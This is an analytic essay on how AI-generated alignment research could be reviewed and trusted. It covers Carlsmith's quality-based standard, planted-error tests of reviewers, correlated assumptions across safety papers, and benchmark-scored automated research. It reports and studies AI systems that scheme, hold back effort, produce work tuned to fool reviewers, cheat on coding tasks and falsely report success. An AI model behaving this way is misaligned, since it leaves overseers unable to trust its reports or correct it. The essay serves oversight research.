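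Alignment researchers do have one clear advantage in that they can run experiments on much of what they study. Experiments don't guarantee that referees will agree on first reading a paper, as the two NeurIPS committees showed. But if two referees disagree about whether a training method makes current models more honest, someone can repeat the experiment with better tests. Yudkowsky and Christiano can't settle their dispute that way, because they disagree largely about systems that nobody has built yet.

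## What alignment standards can rest on

Disputes like the one between Yudkowsky and Christiano may stay unsettled, but Carlsmith suggests that people could still get useful conceptual research from AI systems, even if they can't tell which of its conclusions are true. His argument has three premises:

1. In a field like philosophy, experts largely agree on which work is top quality, even when they disagree about the answers.
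2. A standard for AI research doesn't have to identify the truth. It only has to draw out work as good as the best human work.
3. Enough work of that quality will eventually lead to the truth.

If Carlsmith is right, a reviewer can evaluate the earlier paper on whether AI systems will resist shutdown without knowing the answer. She only needs to recognize that the paper is as good as one by a leading researcher. AI systems could then write hundreds of papers of the same quality, including replies to one another, and the later papers should expose mistakes in the earlier ones.

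Carlsmith considers the remaining disagreement about quality a reason for pessimism. He also sets aside, at this stage, the possibility that the AI systems are scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. A scheming system could insert errors on purpose or hold back its best work, so reviewers would have to hold its papers to a much higher standard before relying on them.

### Whether experts agree on quality

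Most of the evidence that philosophers agree about quality concerns people rather than papers. Raters put the same few departments at the top, but reviewers in other fields often agree only weakly about a single paper. To train a model, an AI company needs verdicts on particular pieces of work, and a high rating for New York University's philosophy department doesn't provide them.

In alignment, people also disagree about which existing research is good, so Carlsmith asks whose idea of top-quality work the AI systems should match. If a company takes all its examples of good work from Christiano's followers, its AI researcher may learn to write papers that Yudkowsky's followers reject from the start. The company can't find out who is right by training the AI further on the same examples.

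One reply is to ask experts narrower questions. Carlsmith thinks analytic philosophers agree reasonably well about whether an argument is new or an objection is forceful. For the shutdown paper, an editor could ask whether the conclusion follows from the four premises, whether the author gives a reason for each one, and whether he answers the best-known objection. Two referees who disagree about shutdown might well give the same answers to these questions.

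Narrow questions don't remove all disagreement. Raters of short philosophical critiques still disagreed, after hours of discussion, about how strong some were. A list of narrow questions also tends to measure whether a paper is acceptable, not whether it is among the best. The toy-world paper, which compares two definitions that nobody uses, would pass every question on the editor's list. Carlsmith's argument depends on experts agreeing about what is top quality, but the narrow questions they are most likely to agree on set only a minimum.

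### Research that only looks good

When a reviewer judges a colleague's paper, she usually knows that the author was trying to get the right answer, and she takes that into account. Carlsmith compares this to a detective checking Bob's alibi. The detective believes Bob partly because his story is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't invent such a story. The same story would be much weaker evidence if Bob were a superintelligence. Reviewers know less about what an AI system was trying to do, so they have to rely more on the paper itself.

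Training an AI on reviewers' approval also makes the papers it produces less reliable as evidence. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a post about using AI for alignment research, objected that selecting for work that looks promising to reviewers also selects for work that fools them. Bowkis and colleagues share this worry.

Suppose that before this training, 20% of an AI system's papers contain an obvious error and another 5% contain a subtle one. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They reject 18.5% of the papers, and about 8% of those they accept are flawed.

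The company then trains the system to win the reviewers' approval. Obvious errors fall to 2%, but subtle errors rise to 10%, because a persuasive paper with a hidden flaw usually earns the same reward as a sound one. Reviewers now reject only 2.8% of the papers, so the research looks much better. But about 9.5% of the accepted papers are flawed, more than before.

Training on approval doesn't have to end this way. If subtle errors had stayed at 5%, only about 4.8% of the accepted papers would be flawed, which is an improvement. But reviewers would reject 2.3% of the papers instead of 2.8%, and they could hardly tell from such a small difference whether subtle errors had stayed at 5%.

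Human authors also write to please referees. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains hidden errors, but think AI research will contain more of them. AI systems may make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers won't know to look for them. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test what the researchers are looking for. Later, AI systems' arguments may become too difficult for people to follow.

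For now, many of the errors are fairly easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests from 2026 in which the models faced impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. Anyone can catch a false report of success by running the code, but it is much harder to catch a false claim that a set of honesty tests is representative.

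### Checking that nothing is missing

People find it easier to confirm an error than to discover one. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike gives the example of a language model that writes an entire code base. Reviewers would miss many of the bugs, but if a second model pointed out a possible bug, they could check it fairly easily. Companies could therefore use AI critics to help people review AI research.

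The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks this solves only half the problem. He can usually check an AI system's claim that a paper lacks some key idea, but he can't check a claim that nothing is missing.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) finds the same problem in ordinary shopping. He expects that if he thoroughly researched a random item in his house, he would usually find a flaw that makes his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. For example, his neck sometimes gets sore at his desk because the screen is at a bad angle. He adjusts to the angle without noticing, and the pain comes only later. Companies have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice, and Wentworth expects alignment work that people delegate to AI to go wrong in the same way.

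This can happen even if the AI is honest. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, also by Wentworth, imagines a client who hires an expert in a subject the client doesn't understand. The expert may hide problems with the work, but the two may also wrongly believe they understand each other, or a well-meaning expert may misjudge what the client wants.

One commenter replied to Wentworth that hidden flaws in a refrigerator matter only if building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them. The reply is good if the choice is between AI research and human research, because people overlook flaws in their own work too. It is less helpful if a company is deciding whether to release a model, because the company can also wait. Wentworth thinks one hard-to-check property of an AI system is enough to block the plan if people's survival depends on that property. He doesn't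 claim that every important property is hard to check.

Reviewers can't prove that a paper has no hidden flaws, but planted errors can show how many they tend to miss. Carlsmith suggests adding subtle mistakes to philosophical arguments, finding people who can't spot them, and testing whether those people do better with AI assistance.

Suppose someone plants 30 errors in a set of alignment papers, and reviewers find 24 of them, or 80%. The reviewers also find eight genuine errors. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the papers originally contained about ten (8 / 0.8), so about two remain. This tells the editor that the papers need another look, even though nobody knows where the remaining errors are.

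A perfect score doesn't prove that reviewers catch every error. Reviewers who miss 5% of errors would still catch all 30 planted ones about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰), and those who miss 10% would do so about 4% of the time.

A bigger problem is that people can only plant errors they can think of. If the real errors were so unusual that reviewers found only 40% of them, the eight they found would be out of about 20, and 12 would remain. Having one AI system hide the errors while others search for them would make the test more realistic, but the result would still apply only to the kinds of errors the first system could invent.

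### Whether enough good work leads to the truth

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, explains why bad ideas eventually disappear in science but can persist indefinitely in philosophy. In a science such as geology, some people work out the right answer early from indirect evidence. They can then collect more and more direct evidence until the doubters accept it. If seven independent lines of evidence don't convince someone that continents move, geologists can go to the middle of the Atlantic and gather more. Philosophers usually have no such way to settle a dispute.

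Byrnes adds that if bad ideas survive, nobody can establish that their defenders are bad philosophers. Those defenders can then rise in the profession and hire others like themselves. If this happens often, it also undermines the agreement about quality that Carlsmith's argument starts from, since experts may agree on what counts as top-quality work partly because of who hired them.

The PhilPapers surveys give some support to this pessimism. Professional philosophers did a lot of careful work between 2009 and 2020, and their answers to the big questions hardly changed. AI systems might do a century's worth of equally careful work in a month without resolving the disagreements. Carlsmith thinks that if people would go on disagreeing about alignment even after vastly more research, some of those making critical decisions could easily remain wrong.

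He thinks philosophy has made progress, most clearly where the work comes closest to something people can formally check, such as a proof, an impossibility result or a clearly valid argument. AI systems could produce many such results, and people could accept them even if they disagree about the premises.

Another reply is to test the methods of review where someone already knows the answers. Carlsmith describes several experiments:

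- One AI system argues for the true answer to a question and another for a false one. Researchers then see whether a judge who starts out ignorant picks the right answer.
- Researchers keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists who don't know string theory then try to reproduce the results with the model's help.
- A model that has seen no data after a certain date forecasts later events, and researchers compare its forecasts with what happened.
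- Researchers build a simple simulated society and ask models to predict its future, then run the simulation to find out.

Such experiments could show that a way of reviewing arguments often misleads people, though they don't reveal which philosophical ideas are right. They are also empirical research, which Carlsmith expects to be safer to automate. He hopes AI systems will first do a lot of this testable work and use it to improve the methods for reviewing the rest.

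A method can do well on every question with a known answer and still fail on the others. Carlsmith suggests looking at how performance changes with difficulty. If people can check physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train a model at level 1 and test it at level 2, which provides some evidence about level 3. Bowkis and colleagues also consider this a leading approach, but point out that people would have to predict how well performance carries over to the hardest tasks, because they can't measure it there. Moving from string theory to alignment involves a change of subject as well as a step up in difficulty.

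### Ten rigorous papers

Even if reviewers could always recognize rigorous work, a company would still have to combine many papers into an overall safety assessment. Suppose it wants to know whether its new model is scheming, and it has ten rigorous papers that each give a different reason to think the model isn't. Each paper has a 20% chance of being misleading. If these chances are independent, the probability that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million (0.2¹⁰). If one sound paper is enough to support the conclusion, the case looks overwhelming.

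Now suppose all ten papers assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, and that this assumption has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, all ten papers mislead, so the chance that they fail together is at least 10%, about a million times the chance in the first calculation.

A referee who reads the papers one at a time can't tell whether their errors are independent or come from a shared assumption. Each paper can have the same 20% chance of misleading even if 10 percentage points of that come from the shared assumption and the rest from the paper's own faults. Even with 20 papers, the chance that all of them mislead is then still at least 10%, whereas a calculation that treats them as independent puts it at about one in a hundred trillion.

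Bowkis and colleagues argue that a safety assessment can be catastrophically wrong in this way even if no single piece of evidence is. Each of the ten papers might conclude only that, if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, it isn't scheming. All ten conclusions could then be true even if the model is scheming.

They expect the problem to be worse when AI systems do the research. Copies of one model share their training, so they are likely to make the same assumptions. The systems can also produce far more papers than people can, which leaves more places for a shared assumption to go unnoticed.

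Rigor does help in one way. A rigorous paper states its premises, so someone preparing the safety assessment can list the premises of all ten papers and see which ones recur. She could then ask for one paper that tests the shared premise, which would be more useful than ten more papers that rely on it. But she can't list a premise that every author thought was too obvious to write down.

She also has to know how the papers fit together. In the example, any one sound paper was enough. Suppose instead that the conclusion depends on a chain of all ten papers, in which one shows that a lie detector works, another that it works on larger models, and so on. If the papers mislead independently of one another, all ten are sound only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If they share the assumption about tests and real use, that rises to about 28%, because they are more likely to fail together. The shared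 assumption therefore somewhat strengthens a conclusion that needs all ten papers, though it greatly weakens one that needs only a single sound paper.

Mistakes can also build up from one model to the next. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of AI systems helps researchers assess the next one. If each assessment had an independent 5% chance of being badly wrong, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations would be about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Assessors therefore have to consider both whether a new model is safe and whether people will be able to evaluate the research it produces.

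Researchers have proposed methods, including debate between AI systems, that split a hard question into parts people can judge more easily. Bowkis and colleagues think the existing methods may not work for safety assessments, because none has a good way to combine the answers when their uncertainties are correlated.

### When a benchmark replaces the reviewer

Some research can be evaluated without people judging papers. Chen and colleagues had their agents work on ten known faults partly because they could check whether a fix worked with a benchmark instead of relying on fallible human judgment.

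The agents tried to improve a model's results on three to five benchmarks for each fault. A method's score on each benchmark was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one, and its overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 60%, 50% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score about 31% overall, compared with an ordinary average of 40%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero overall, however well it did on the others.

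The agents never saw the test questions and weren't told that Chen and colleagues had held out another benchmark for each fault. On all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on that held-out benchmark. When the agents worked on just one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

Readers who disagree about what makes a good alignment paper can all accept such a score, because it doesn't depend on how persuasive the agent's reasoning is. The remaining checks on rigor were narrow enough for an AI monitor to carry out. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before it saw any results. The monitor rejected the method if the code differed materially from the paper, or if the paper left out a detail needed to repeat the work.

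People still had to decide what to measure. Chen and colleagues chose the faults and the benchmarks, and they read about 25 of each benchmark's questions and 25 model responses before accepting it. This was far less work than reviewing the agents' output, since the trial used a few dozen benchmarks and produced 1,601 methods. But a mistake in choosing a benchmark would affect every method the agents developed with it.

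People also have to decide which side effects are acceptable. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. The winning methods all lowered scores for following instructions, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of the ten faults. They passed because the test was too small to distinguish drops of that size from chance. Anyone using one of these methods would have to run a larger test or decide that the possible loss was worth it.

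The benchmarks also only approximate real use. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements last after extensive further training on other tasks. New or rare faults may have no benchmark at all, so the agents would have no score to improve. Other faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days, which would make each test take much longer.

The same limits apply to more capable models. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65% in an automated audit of all ten faults. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%, but neither score is enough to determine whether the model is safe to release.

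### What each use requires

How much agreement a standard needs, and about what, depends on what people do with the verdict.

| Use | What people need to agree on | What happens if they are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting a paper as evidence | whether it is rigorous enough | others can still challenge it |
| Rewarding a model in training | rigor or a measured result, and their verdicts must also be accurate | the model learns to exploit the mistake |
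| Allocating effort | importance, but only roughly | good projects go without funding |
| Deciding to deploy | whether the safety assessment is correct, and how much risk is acceptable | the harm may be irreversible |

**Admitting a paper** requires the least of reviewers. Two referees who disagree about whether AI systems will resist shutdown can both accept the shutdown paper as evidence, as long as its author claims no more than he has shown. Journals can also be stricter with AI systems than with people. In an earlier example, requiring three reviewers to approve a paper kept out most of the unsound papers but also 27% of the sound ones. That loss is serious when each paper takes a person months to write, but much smaller when an agent that costs a few dollars an hour writes them.

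**Rewarding a model** requires reviewers to be accurate more than it requires them to agree. Random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of verdicts and only slow the model's learning, but the model learns to exploit a bias that reviewers share. The people who preferred padded reviews to the shorter originals would teach a model to pad its papers, and would do so faster if they all agreed. Before using reviewers' verdicts in training, a company should test the reviewers with planted errors and questions whose answers it knows. It should keep testing them during training, because the model's errors will change as it learns what they miss.

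**Allocating effort** depends on importance, and competent reviewers can differ 25-fold about that without either having made a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues count allocation among the tasks that are hard to supervise, because someone has to judge both whether each line of research is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. But funders can proceed without settling the disagreement by giving some money to people who think deception is the main danger and some to people who don't, which protects them if either group is wrong. They only need enough agreement to decide roughly how to divide the money. A standard for rigor can help them exclude careless projects, but it can't help them find problems that nobody is working on.

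The decision to deploy a model can't rest on rigor alone, because what matters is whether the model is safe. Carlsmith points out that in most AI research, a company can try again after a failed training run. But if its safety assessment is badly wrong, it may not get another chance.

Suppose releasing a scheming model would do 1,000 times as much harm as releasing a safe one would do good. The company should then release the model only if the chance that it is scheming is below about 0.1% (1 / 1,001). In the example of the ten papers, there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case the papers provide no evidence about whether the model is scheming. If the chance of scheming would be 20% without the papers, it is still at least 2% with them (10% of 20%), which is about 20 times the limit.

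One credible dissenter can be enough reason not to release a model, whereas a journal editor could publish a disputed paper and invite the dissenter to reply. If two equally credible experts put the chance of scheming at 0.05% and 5%, the average is about 2.5%, well over the limit. The experts also have to agree on the limit itself. Someone who thinks the harm would be only 100 times the benefit would accept a risk of nearly 1%, and no research on the model can show which limit is right.
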